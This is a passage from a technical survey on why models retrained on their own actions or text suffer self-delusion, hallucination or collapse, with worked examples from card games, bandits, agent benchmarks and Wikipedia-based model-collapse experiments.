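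Douglas and colleagues treat this error as a variant of self-delusion. Here the action seems to be evidence of which kind of player is acting, and so of how well that player will finish. This makes the agent overly cautious, and it avoids plans that require several good moves in a row.

Retraining on wins corrects this. After one round, the records come from a player who always wins after starting with a diamond but still wins half the time after starting with a heart. Each further round doubles the odds that the player starts with a diamond.

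| Rounds of training on wins | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning after a first diamond | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1 | 9/10 |
| 5 | 8/9 | 1 | 17/18 |

The overall chance of winning rises with every round of training, but the first round lowers the chance of playing the better first card from 1/2 to 1/3. The second round only brings it back to 1/2, the rate for random players. Someone who checked only the first card after one round might conclude that training was making the model worse.

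This repair uses only wins, but the repair for self-delusion also needs the failures. A developer can do both by keeping every run and putting its true result at the start of the record. When the model acts, a success marker at the start makes it imitate its winning runs. Anyone estimating the model's chance of winning has to leave the marker out, because the model will predict success if the record already starts with "success".

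### The theorem and its assumptions

The card game is an example of a theorem by Douglas and colleagues. It concerns games with a fixed starting position, a fixed number of moves and finitely many positions and actions. The reward is either 1 or 0, and its probability depends only on the final position and action. The starting policy must give every action some probability in every position. One round of retraining replaces the policy π with

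G(π)(a | s) = the probability that π took action a in position s, given that the game ended in a reward

The theorem states that repeating this operation leads to an optimal policy. The proof begins with games of a single move. By the formula in the first section, the odds between two actions after k rounds are

π_k(a₁) / π_k(a₂) = π₀(a₁) / π₀(a₂) × ( p(R | a₁) / p(R | a₂) )^k

where p(R | a) is the chance of a reward after action a. If a₁ is even slightly better, the last factor grows without limit.

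For longer games, the proof works backwards from the last move, which is a game of a single move and so improves as above. Once the later moves have settled, each earlier action has a stable chance of reward, and the same argument applies to it. Until then, that chance can change from round to round, which is why the odds of a first diamond halved once before they began to double.

The direction of the KL divergence matters in this theorem. In the main text, the divergence that shrinks to zero is D(π*‖π_k), where π* is the optimal policy. The appendix reverses it to D(π_k‖π*), which is generally infinite after any finite number of rounds. In the card game, for example, it is infinite because the model always gives some probability to a first heart, while the optimal policy gives it none.

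Reinforcement learning researchers had studied nearly the same procedure under the name reward-weighted regression. It multiplies the probability of each action by the average reward that follows it, then rescales the results to add up to one. This is exactly the operation G when rewards are 0 and 1. In *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (2021), Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues proved that reward-weighted regression reaches an optimal policy in a broad class of environments, including ones with continuous actions. They assumed exact updates, positive rewards and a starting policy that can take every action. They also proved that no round makes the policy worse. In a game with a single move, the old success rate is the average chance of success across actions. The new rate is the average of the squared chances divided by the old rate, and this can't be lower than the old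 rate.

The card game breaks one of these assumptions because some positions have no chance of a reward. After a diamond and a heart, every continuation loses, so it is impossible to condition on the game ending in a reward. This seems to be a technicality, since *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes the extension to zero rewards as straightforward.

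The theorem's main claim therefore has independent support, but the theorem leaves open how long the process takes. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives the example of two slot-machine arms that pay out with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A player who picks them equally often succeeds half the time. One round of training on successes raises the success rate to (0.495² + 0.505²) / (0.495 + 0.505) = 0.50005, which is 1 percent of the possible gain. By the odds formula, the better arm would take 110 rounds to reach a 90 percent share.

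Russo proved that the relative gain from a round depends on how much the chances of success vary among the actions the policy takes, compared with their average. If they vary little, the round barely changes the policy. Because a policy that has barely changed has also barely improved, developers can use a small change as a warning sign. They can check for it by comparing the old and new policies on the successful runs they already have, without new runs or labels.

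### Too few games, or a biased grader

The proofs use exact probabilities, but a developer has only a sample. Suppose the card-game model learns from 20 games by random players. Three diamonds come up in one game out of eight, so the chance that the best plan never occurs in the sample is

(7/8)^20 = 0.069

or about 7 percent. Every win in such a sample starts with a heart. A model that copied these wins exactly would give a first diamond a probability of zero, and no number of later rounds could bring it back, because zero times anything is still zero. A neural network would probably keep a small probability for the diamond, but it would have to stumble on the full sequence to learn its value. Longer plans are much easier to miss. If the game required ten diamonds in a row, even 1,000 random games would miss the best plan 38 percent of the time.

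*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar effect in language models. When reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, those that the model already gave often gain more than rare ones. One reason is a selection bias: a common solution is more likely to turn up among the sampled attempts, so it is more likely to get the reward. Under the theorem, equally good answers keep their proportions, but with finite samples the rare ones can disappear. (Text models can lose rare content in a similar way, as a later section describes.)

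*SIFR* (2026) reports that the same kind of loop caused collapse in flow models, which generate data such as images by gradually transforming random noise. Repeated training on the model's own reward-weighted samples concentrated its output around the highest-scoring results. The paper adds that positive weights train the model to imitate samples but give it no direct signal to unlearn what failed. Exact probabilities avoid this second problem because they must add up to one, so raising some lowers the rest.

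The other weak point is the reward. Repeated retraining can turn a grader bias too small to notice in a single round into a strong habit. Suppose two actions are equally good and equally common, but the grader passes one of them 10 percent more often. Each round multiplies that action's odds by 1.1, so after 20 rounds its odds have grown by a factor of 1.1^20 = 6.7 and its share has risen from 50 to 87 percent. The same bias can make a model worse. If the favored action succeeds 50 percent of the time and the other 52 percent, the grader passes them 55 and 52 percent of the time, and the worse action reaches a 75 percent share after 20 rounds.

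A developer can also introduce such a distortion by rescaling an accurate reward. Štrupl and colleagues compare an arm that always gives a reward of 1 with an arm that gives 2 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. The first arm is better because its average reward is 1, while the second arm's is 2/3. But if a developer replaces each reward r with 3^r, perhaps to make all rewards positive, the averages become 3 and 11/3, and training steers the model to the worse arm. Earlier work had claimed that transformations of this kind were harmless.

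Russo found a related problem with filters that keep only the highest-scoring runs. In a simulation with 100 arms, one reliably gave a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 averaged 0.5 and swung between very high and very low rewards. A moderately high cutoff picked out the reliable arm faster than training on the plain reward would have. When the cutoff was too high, only the volatile arms' occasional lucky results passed, so the filter favored those arms and performance fell.

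### Tic-tac-toe

To test the theorem in practice, Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer with 2.68 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe. They used a marker to prompt it for wins, had it play 10,000 games against an opponent who moved at random, trained it on these games, and repeated the process once. They don't mention filtering the games, but each record included the winner, so they could use the marker to select for wins in the next round. A win scored 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0.

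| Model asked for victory | Score going first | Score going second | Incoherence going first | Incoherence going second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.713 | 0.615 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.823 | 0.678 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.833 | 0.683 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model's play clearly improved, and nearly all of the gain came in the first round. It also played better when going second, although it had gone first in all of its training games. It was still far from perfect play, which never loses and beats a random opponent almost every time.

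The incoherence columns give the KL divergence between the model's choices with and without the request for victory. A value of zero means the model already plays to win without being asked. The divergence fell after the first round and rose after the second, and when going first, the model ended up slightly less coherent than it started. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theory predicts a decline only in the limit of many rounds, and the card game results support this caution. The incoherence of the first card, calculated in the same way, rose from 0.057 for the random players to 0.059 after one round, before falling to 0.028 after four.

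Two rounds of tic-tac-toe are therefore too few to refute the theorem. The experiment shows that a model can play better after training on its own games, but it doesn't confirm the theorem's explanation that the model improves because it stops treating its later moves as someone else's. The paper's introduction also describes the retrained models as more coherent, which these numbers don't support.

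### Models with more than one goal

The theorem covers a single goal that never changes. Many systems take a goal as an input, and their failed runs can be relabeled as successes at a different goal. If a robot tried to reach the door and ended up at the window, the run can serve as an example of how to reach the window. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) showed that retraining on relabeled runs can make a policy worse, and that repeating the process can make it worse every time.

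*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that we can check by hand, with two goals, A and B, and two buttons. Button A leads to goal A 60 percent of the time and otherwise to goal B, and button B does the reverse. The best policy presses the button that matches the goal and succeeds 60 percent of the time.

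Suppose a model starts with this policy, and people ask for each goal equally often. We label each run with the goal it reached, regardless of which goal was requested. Of the runs that reached A, 60 percent used button A, and the other 40 percent were failed attempts at B. So when asked for A, the retrained model presses button A only 60 percent of the time. Its success rate drops to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent and stays there in further rounds. More data or a larger model wouldn't help, because the calculation already uses exact probabilities.

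Eysenbach and colleagues trace the problem to an averaging step. Relabeling first averages the policies for all goals into one, then reweights that average by how well each action serves each goal. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can hurt performance more than the reweighting improves it. If the model collects runs for only one goal, there is nothing to average, and with exact updates the method reaches the optimum. This agrees with the theorem of Douglas and colleagues, whose tic-tac-toe model also collected its games with victory as its only goal.

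How much the blending matters depends on the task. Eysenbach and colleagues corrected for it by training a second policy that ignores the goal and dividing out its influence. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, the correction improved the median result by a negligible 3 percent. The median improvement rose to 149 percent when they skewed the mix of actions in these tasks, and to 62 percent when they skewed the mix of goals. Štrupl and colleagues proved that, under certain further conditions, relabeling is close to optimal in nearly deterministic environments. Discarding the runs that missed their intended goal avoids the blending entirely, but it slows learning because far fewer examples remain.

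### What carries over to language models

Douglas and colleagues suggest that predictor-policy incoherence may partly explain why language models need carefully written prompts to perform well. A model trained on text by people of every skill level may respond to a problem as an average writer would, unless the prompt suggests a more skilled writer.

The paper also discusses leaving the two errors in place on purpose. A developer could design training data so that a model simulates agents with mistaken ideas about what they control or which long plans they could carry out. This might limit dangerous abilities in an otherwise capable model. But by the paper's own argument, these limits should fade as the model trains further on its own actions and their results.

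Recent work by G. and Lindsey offers some evidence on whether language models anticipate what they will write later. They gave models open-ended prompts that allowed answers on many topics. Models with further training after pretraining had largely settled on a topic before producing the first word, while models with pretraining alone had not. When the researchers started the answer on a different topic, the model became less certain about what came next. The models with further training seem to partly avoid the card-game error, since their predictions at the outset already reflect how they will continue.

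But the theorem describes a different kind of training from the one that produced related effects in these experiments. The extra confidence on a model's own text, described in the previous section, had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, which used no fresh samples from the model. The effect was also essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion. These results don't show whether a model correctly values a difficult plan whose success depends on the model's own later moves. Testing that requires tasks in which the model acts and the environment returns a result.

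## Language-model agents trained on the results of their own actions

The padlock experiment used real outcomes to correct a small network's predictions. Language models act in settings with much more text and many more possible actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried similar training on language models that shop online, plan trips and look for objects in a simulated house. These agents learn from expert demonstrations and from what happens when they take actions the expert didn't.

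### Two ways to use alternative actions

A demonstration lists situations and the action an expert took in each. For every situation, a program tries several other actions and records the text that comes back, such as an error message or a new web page, but no one scores these results.

The first method, implicit world modeling, trains the model to predict what follows an action:

loss = − sum over records of log p(next situation | situation, action)

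On a flight-booking site, for example, the model might learn which error message follows an invalid date. The training set also includes the results of the expert's actions. The same model then trains on the expert's choices in the usual way.

In the second method, self-reflection, the model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and the result of each, and explains in writing why the expert's action was better. It then trains to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the situation alone. In one example, where a customer has a $20 budget, the model explains that the $30 red shirt is the right color but too expensive, while the $15 blue shirt meets both requirements.

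### How close the first method is to the padlock remedy

Implicit world modeling trains a model to predict the chance of a result given an action, the same quantity that retraining corrected in the padlock game. The training data contains the actual results of actions, including failures. In ALFWorld, the household simulation, the program randomly chose eight permitted actions besides the expert's for each situation. With the expert's action included, this gave nine records for each of 21,031 situations, or 189,279 in total.

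We can use the prize puzzle to work out what such a mixture teaches. Suppose there are N boxes with one prize, and the expert always opens the right one. The program also opens K other boxes, which all contain frogs. One record in every K + 1 then ends in a prize, so the model learns

P(prize | a box is opened) = 1 / (1 + K)

The correct probability is 1/N. Training on demonstrations alone (K = 0) gives a probability of 1, the full delusion. With 20 boxes and eight alternatives opened, the model learns 11 percent instead of the correct 5 percent. Opening all 19 alternatives gives exactly 5 percent. The method also supplies the information missing from recorded demonstrations, because the program can return to the same situation and look in the other boxes.

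Training here still ends with the expert's choices, rather than with the model's own games as in the padlock experiment. This could bring back the model's habit of acting as if it had information it lacks. The agent also leaves the expert's path for only one action at a time, so it gets little practice with situations that result from several of its own mistakes.

Self-reflection resembles the remedy less and may carry its own risk. A model that has seen the results writes explanations used to train a model that hasn't seen them. If an explanation mentions that a drawer was empty, the trained model could learn to claim that drawers are empty before opening them.

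### What the agents gained

Zhang and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks, using the same number of training steps for each method. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Benchmark | Task | Imitation only | World modeling | Self-reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld | Simulated experiments | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
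| TravelPlanner | Multi-day trips | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 | Calling software tools | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench | Customer service | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA | Questions that need web searches | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop | Online shopping | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| WebArena-Lite | Using websites | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The numbers are success rates in percent, except for SearchQA, where they measure overlap with the correct answer. Both methods beat imitation for every model on every benchmark, by 0.6 to 18.4 points. On WebShop, an eighth of the demonstrations was enough to beat imitation of the full set. Models that started from either method also scored higher after reinforcement learning than models that started from imitation.

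One comparison isolates the effect of seeing real results fairly well. The researchers had a model write reasons for the expert's actions without seeing any alternatives or their results. Training on these reasons lowered the WebShop score from 47.3 to 25.0 and the ALFWorld score from 80.5 to 74.2. Training on self-reflection, in which the model explained the same actions after seeing the results, raised both scores. The researchers suspect that the reasons written without results contained invented facts.

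World modeling also improved steadily as the number of alternatives grew. We would expect this from the formula above, but also from the simpler explanation that more data about an environment helps. A model may also score higher because it has learned a site's pages and error messages. To find out whether a corrected belief caused the gains, researchers would have to compare the model's predicted chance of each result with the real rate, before and after training. World modeling trains that prediction directly and very likely improves it, but the task scores don't show how much this contributed to the gains.

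### Models that repeat early choices

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on the multi-armed bandit. Google's Gemma2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, read a list of their earlier button presses and rewards, reasoned briefly and chose the next button. With ten buttons and 50 turns, the smallest model tried 40 percent of the buttons on average and the two larger ones 65 percent. The models soon settled on the best button they had found without trying the rest.

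In another test, a program rather than the model generated the history of choices, picking buttons at random and then repeating the last one up to 100 times. The smallest model chose the most frequent button 96 percent of the time, even when its rewards were low, while the largest did so only 14 percent of the time. The imitator that counted its own choices as evidence made the same mistake in the earlier bandit calculation. Schmied and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from supervised pretraining. Since the repetitions carried no information about the buttons, the test comes close to measuring self-delusion. But it records the model's choices and not its beliefs, so it can't distinguish self-delusion from a simple tendency to copy recent text.

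The largest model had a different problem. The researchers asked it to apply UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that adds a bonus to the average reward of each rarely tried button and picks the button with the highest total. The model identified the right button in 87 percent of its calculations, but it pressed the recommended button only 21 percent of the time and the best button it had already tried 58 percent of the time. A false belief about the buttons can't explain this. Predictor-policy incoherence might, because exploring only helps if later moves use what it finds, but the experiment didn't test that.

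The researchers then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning on their own reasoning and the rewards they earned. Both models' rewards came closer to those of an ideal player. The 2-billion-parameter model explored less at first, but later tried 12 percent more of the buttons than before training. In histories with up to ten repetitions, it chose the most frequent button 35 percent of the time, down from 70 percent, but it still chose that button often after many repetitions. In tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, the same model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

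A bonus for trying new buttons during training further increased the share of buttons the model tried, from 50 to 70 percent. So without the bonus, the model's own runs didn't supply all the variety it needed.

Plain imitation worked even better in this task. After training on 32,000 runs of UCB, the small model performed about as well as UCB. This fits the theory of self-delusion, because UCB chooses its actions using only the visible history.

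### Search agents with a hinted teacher

A failure reported in July 2026 shows that real feedback somewhere in the loop isn't enough. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used self-distillation, which trains a model to reproduce without a hint what it would have said with the hint. (A later section covers its effects on safety.)

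The model made five attempts at each question. For each attempt, the hint was another attempt that had succeeded, if there was one. A copy of the model read the hint and gave probabilities for every next token in the original attempt. Training then moved the probabilities the model gave without the hint toward the copy's. The attempts included results from a real search engine, but training used only the tokens the model had written.

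The success rate stayed near zero for most of training. The teacher, a copy of the model that was given hints, often performed better than the student, so a weak teacher can't be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues found that the model had fallen into standard patterns of reasoning and searching that looked varied but had little to do with the question, which they call decoding collapse. Comparing the teacher with the student then provided little useful information.

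The method also depends on the success it is supposed to produce. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of the other four can serve as a hint is

1 − (1 − p)^4

This is 38 percent at a success rate of 11.4 percent, the untrained model's average on the seven test sets, but only 4 percent at a success rate of 1 percent. A model that gets worse therefore also loses most of its training signal. The share of usable attempts did shrink during training.

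Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse to inconsistent teaching. The teacher was the same model as the student, so it changed with every update, and its guidance also changed with the hint. A hint also let the teacher act as if it had already found the useful evidence, while the student still had to find it. Similarly, an expert who knows where the prize is can name the right box but has little reason to show anyone how to look for it.

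The average test score rose from 0.114 to 0.206 when the teacher was updated more slowly. Its weights were a running average, 95 percent old and 5 percent new at each step. Reinforcement learning on whether the final answer was correct reached 0.348 from the same starting model, so the agent could learn from its own searches. The failure came from the way self-distillation turned those searches into a training signal. This doesn't contradict the padlock result, because self-distillation here didn't train on the environment's responses.

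### Measuring beliefs separately from actions

Of the retraining experiments described so far, only the padlock experiment measures delusion itself. The agent studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues rely mainly on task scores, and Schmied and colleagues measure patterns of choice. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why scores and choices do not reliably show what an agent believes.

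Researchers had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity to estimate where it believed it was and whether it believed it had the key. They also inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, then calculated how much value a move gave up compared with the best move under the model's estimated beliefs. This loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before acting.

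The model's estimated beliefs about the grid had become less precise as its moves improved, so the improvement did not come from more precise beliefs. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then walked into the wall. The classifiers may have had more trouble decoding beliefs from the model's activity after it reasoned. The experiment involved no retraining and no hidden facts, but it gives researchers a way to check whether training on real results changes what an agent expects or only what it does.

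### Guessing like someone who knows

Researchers have also proposed self-delusion as a cause of hallucination, in which a language model generates fluent but false text. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, someone asks a model about a research paper. The model can't identify the author and happens to write "Maxwell". It then treats its own statement as evidence and builds on it, as the fast-food chatbot described earlier did.

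Self-delusion explains why the model sticks with Maxwell, but not why it named anyone in the first place. In *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), Leo Gao traces such guesses to behavior cloning, or training a model to copy what people do. People who know a fact state it without asking or expressing doubt. A model that copies them but doesn't know the fact will do the same with a guess. Gao expresses this with a sum over the hidden information h:

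P(x) = sum over h of P(x | h) × P(h)

Drawing a statement x from this sum is equivalent to drawing h at random and then writing as if one had observed h. Suppose ten authors are equally plausible and every writer in the training data knew the right one. The model will produce each author's name a tenth of the time, always in a confident tone, and will be wrong nine times out of ten. The same mechanism makes a model produce too many questions when it has more information than the people it imitates.

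According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman made a similar argument about fine-tuning in a 2023 talk. If a training example pairs a question about the name of the Han Solo film with the answer "Solo", a model that already has this fact learns to answer correctly, but a model without it learns to answer even when it lacks the facts. The people who write such examples usually can't tell whether the model has the fact. Schulman proposed using examples to teach models to express doubt, and reinforcement learning to teach them when to do so.

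Reinforcement learning can do this because the reward can make a wrong answer cost more than a refusal. *KnowRL* (2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. With a chance p of being right, answering pays better than refusing if

2p − (1 − p) > 1, or p > 2/3

If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model with any chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing than by not answering. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination persists because most evaluations reward guessing in this way. The paper traces the origin of hallucination to pretraining, where a model will make errors if it can't distinguish false statements from true ones. This explanation doesn't assume that writers know more than the model or that the model misreads its own words.

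The reward also has to cover factual accuracy. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) found that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning made hallucinations more common, and that checking the facts in every reasoning step reduced them.

### Training on checked answers

In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tested the behavior-cloning account by changing the answers a model learned to copy. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on 3,468 conversations, then asked it for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

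| Answers used for training | Supported claims | Share of claims supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Written by the model, unchecked | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Written by the model, checked against Wikipedia | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Written by people, cut to what the model could recall | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

The model's own unchecked answers did not help, which agrees with the box example. Checking them helped, although part of the gain came from first asking the model for longer drafts. Without that step, 37.8 percent of claims had support.

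For the last row of the table, Becker and colleagues broke each human answer into claims and tested the original model on each claim with five questions, sampling two replies per question. They kept a claim if replies to at least two questions supported it and replies to no more than two contradicted it. Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but the model also refused half of the requests and made half as many supported claims. The biographies it did write had about ten supported claims each, the same as after ordinary training, and about 8 unsupported claims instead of 18. Some of that improvement is due to selection, since the model probably still wrote about the better-known people.

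Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check their own answers. The model gives an answer, generates a verification question, answers that too, and then replies or abstains depending on whether the two answers agree. This reduced hallucination rates by 9.7 to 53.3 percent, while recall fell by 0.4 to 5.7 percent. The training comes closest to the Maxwell problem because the model learns to check its first answer instead of building on it. The check would still miss a mistake that the model makes consistently in both answers.

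These studies count false statements, and that count can fall because a model guesses less often or because it stops believing its guesses. A direct test would record a model's confidence in "Maxwell" before and after the model writes it, and compare both figures with how often such guesses are right.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) conclude that there is a cause unrelated to guessing, which is that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. They fine-tuned models on 8,000 facts the models already knew and 8,000 they didn't. As a model learned the new facts, its accuracy on other familiar facts fell by about 15 points. Training on familiar facts alone caused no such drop. New facts about invented, realistic names caused forgetting, while up to a million facts about random identifiers caused almost none. If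 the model were just learning to answer without knowing, both kinds of facts should have done similar damage.

Self-distillation reduced the drop to about 2 points here, although it had failed with the search agents. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model without any hint, used to keep the student's answers from drifting, which is easier than teaching a new skill. The result weakens Schulman's explanation for facts that a model forgets during fine-tuning. It is less informative about facts the model never knew, because the experiment counts an answer as a hallucination only if the model previously answered that question correctly.

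## Text models retrained on their own text

The agents in the previous section learned from results that an environment supplied. Most evidence for collapse comes from a loop without an environment, in which one model writes ordinary text and the next learns to predict it.

### Wikipedia articles after nine generations

The experiment that made the claim famous appeared in *Nature* in July 2024. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with only 125 million parameters, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The researchers trained the next model on these continuations, which formed a dataset as large as the original. They then had that model continue the original blocks, and repeated the process with each new model.

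They measured performance by perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and a model with a perplexity of 34 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles.

In one setting, the later models trained only on model-written text. The paper describes the damage as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means that perplexity rose from 20 to 28, or by 40 percent, although a starting value of 20 is hard to reconcile with the average of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the graphs in an earlier version of the paper and describe perplexity rising at first, then leveling off at 12.5 to 50 percent above that of the first model. In the other setting, every new training set also included a random tenth of the original data,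 and performance fell only slightly. People had written every prompt, so the models still had some exposure to human text even in the first setting.

The text deteriorated more visibly. The first model continued a passage about medieval church towers with slightly muddled sentences about church architecture. Nine generations later, the continuation was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. To test whether this repetition caused the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues penalized the models for repeating themselves, but the penalty doubled the perplexity.

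They also used the first model to measure how probable its successors' text was. Over the generations, the first model assigned high probability to more and more of the text. But the later models also wrote some text that the first model would practically never have produced. So the models were losing rare content while adding errors of their own.

Shumailov and colleagues name three sources of error that build up over generations. Statistical approximation error, which they consider the main one, arises because a finite sample never exactly matches the distribution it came from. Functional expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the limits of the learning procedure and would remain even with unlimited data and a model able to represent that data.

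### How chance removes rare content

We can study the first source of error alone by imagining a perfect learner. Each generation takes n random draws from the previous generation's distribution, and the frequencies in this sample become the new distribution. Biologists use the same model, called Wright-Fisher drift, for gene variants in a small population. Riis (2026) proved in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that retraining a simple word-frequency model on its own unfiltered text is exactly this process.

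Suppose n is 100 and a particular item has a frequency of 1 percent. The chance that it doesn't appear in the next sample is

0.99^100 = 0.37

There is also a 37 percent chance that it appears exactly once and keeps its frequency, and a 26 percent chance that it appears more than once and becomes more common. The average over all these cases is still 1 percent, so drift doesn't favor common items over rare ones. But a rare item is much closer to zero, and an item that reaches zero can't come back.

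Diversity, on the other hand, does shrink on average. We can measure it as the chance that two items drawn at random from the distribution are of different kinds. When we draw twice from the new sample, putting the first item back, there is a 1/n chance of drawing the very same entry both times, in which case the two can't differ. Otherwise the two entries are independent draws from the old distribution. Therefore

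expected new diversity = (1 − 1/n) × old diversity

With n = 100, diversity falls by 1 percent per generation on average. Since 0.99^69 = 0.50, it halves in about 69 generations.

Nothing in the process pulls a frequency back to where it started. If our item falls from 1 percent to zero, the next model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it again. If another item falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, the next model learns the 2 percent frequency, because the sample contains no trace of the earlier value. Each frequency drifts until it reaches 0 or 100 percent, where it stays. Shumailov and colleagues show that the chance of ending at 100 percent equals the starting frequency, so an item that starts at 1 percent eventually disappears in 99 cases out of 100. A lucky draw can restore a frequency, but only information from outside the sample can do so reliably or bring back an item that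 has vanished. Fresh human text can supply this information, and the next section covers how much is enough.

Real training sets are far larger than 100 items. With a billion independent draws per generation, diversity would take about 700 million generations to halve. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly note that the time until only one item is left grows in proportion to the sample size multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. They put the stock of public text at about a quadrillion tokens and conclude that, if we take this mathematical model at face value, people could train trillions of AI models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

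But rare content disappears much sooner. If a word occurs once in a corpus of n words, the chance that the next corpus lacks it is (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 37 percent for any large n. The chance that it is gone after ten generations is about 84 percent. A bigger corpus protects a rare word only if it contains more copies of that word. Average diversity can therefore stay almost constant while most words that occurred once at the start disappear.

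### Trained models compared with pure drift

The drift calculation doesn't fit the 2024 experiment exactly, because Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing tokens at random. Beam search systematically favors common text, whereas drift doesn't favor any kind of text.

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, made a cleaner comparison using models that predict each word from the two before it. The models first trained on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*, then on random samples of the same size from their own output. After twelve generations, the training text contained 20 percent of its original rare words for Darwin and 18 percent for Melville. A simulation of pure drift, with no adjustable parameters, predicted the same two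 percentages. Over those twelve generations, the models' perplexity on human text grew by a factor of 7.7 for Darwin and 4.1 for Melville.

Le also repeated the OPT-125m experiment with random sampling and without human prompts. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 in ten generations, a larger increase than in the original experiment. Because Le made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the missing prompts. Yet the text kept 59 percent of its rare words, more than the 33 percent expected from drift.

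Le suspected that the pretrained weights were resupplying rare words, because each generation started from a fresh copy of the original OPT-125m and not from its predecessor. Le tested this on research abstracts that people wrote after Meta had trained the model, with 30 percent new human text in every generation. Compared with a model trained only on human text, the models that restarted from the original weights had an extra loss of 0.48 per rare word. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights had an extra loss of 0.83, and theirs was still rising. The original weights therefore act as a reserve of human text that the loop can't deplete, and many experiments on "purely synthetic" training contain such a reserve.

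Some reported collapses are also faster than drift can explain, and a software setting may have caused them. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) studied vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A computer's random numbers depend on a starting number called the seed. If a researcher gives vLLM one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every text in the batch gets the same random draws, and the same words tend to appear at the same positions in unrelated texts. If the researcher reuses the seed in the next generation, the draws again favor the words that training has just made more likely.

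After three generations of this, the share of unique four-word sequences fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in a model with 1.6 billion parameters. In seven models from five families, it fell to between 0.045 and 0.38. The share stayed at 0.98 or above when each prompt had its own seed and nothing else changed. In the drift calculation, shared draws make a large sample behave like a very small one, and reusing them turns random drift into a steady push in one direction.

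Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which makes no random draws, so this artifact can't explain their results. But Liu and Han found the same pattern in a published study of model collapse that used Gemma-2-27B, a larger model from Google. In one round of the study's released data, three quarters of the texts appeared between 54 and 60 times each. Liu and Han did not check other studies, or how much the copies affected this study's conclusions.

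Even with corrected seeds, self-training degraded all eight models that Liu and Han tested. Five drifted slowly, with perplexity after three generations ranging from a third higher to about double. The other three became incoherent. One of them, Granite-3.3-2B, produced long runs of symbols in 93 percent of its texts, but almost all of its four-word sequences were still unique, so measuring variety alone would not have revealed the problem.

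### Three rounds with OLMo-2

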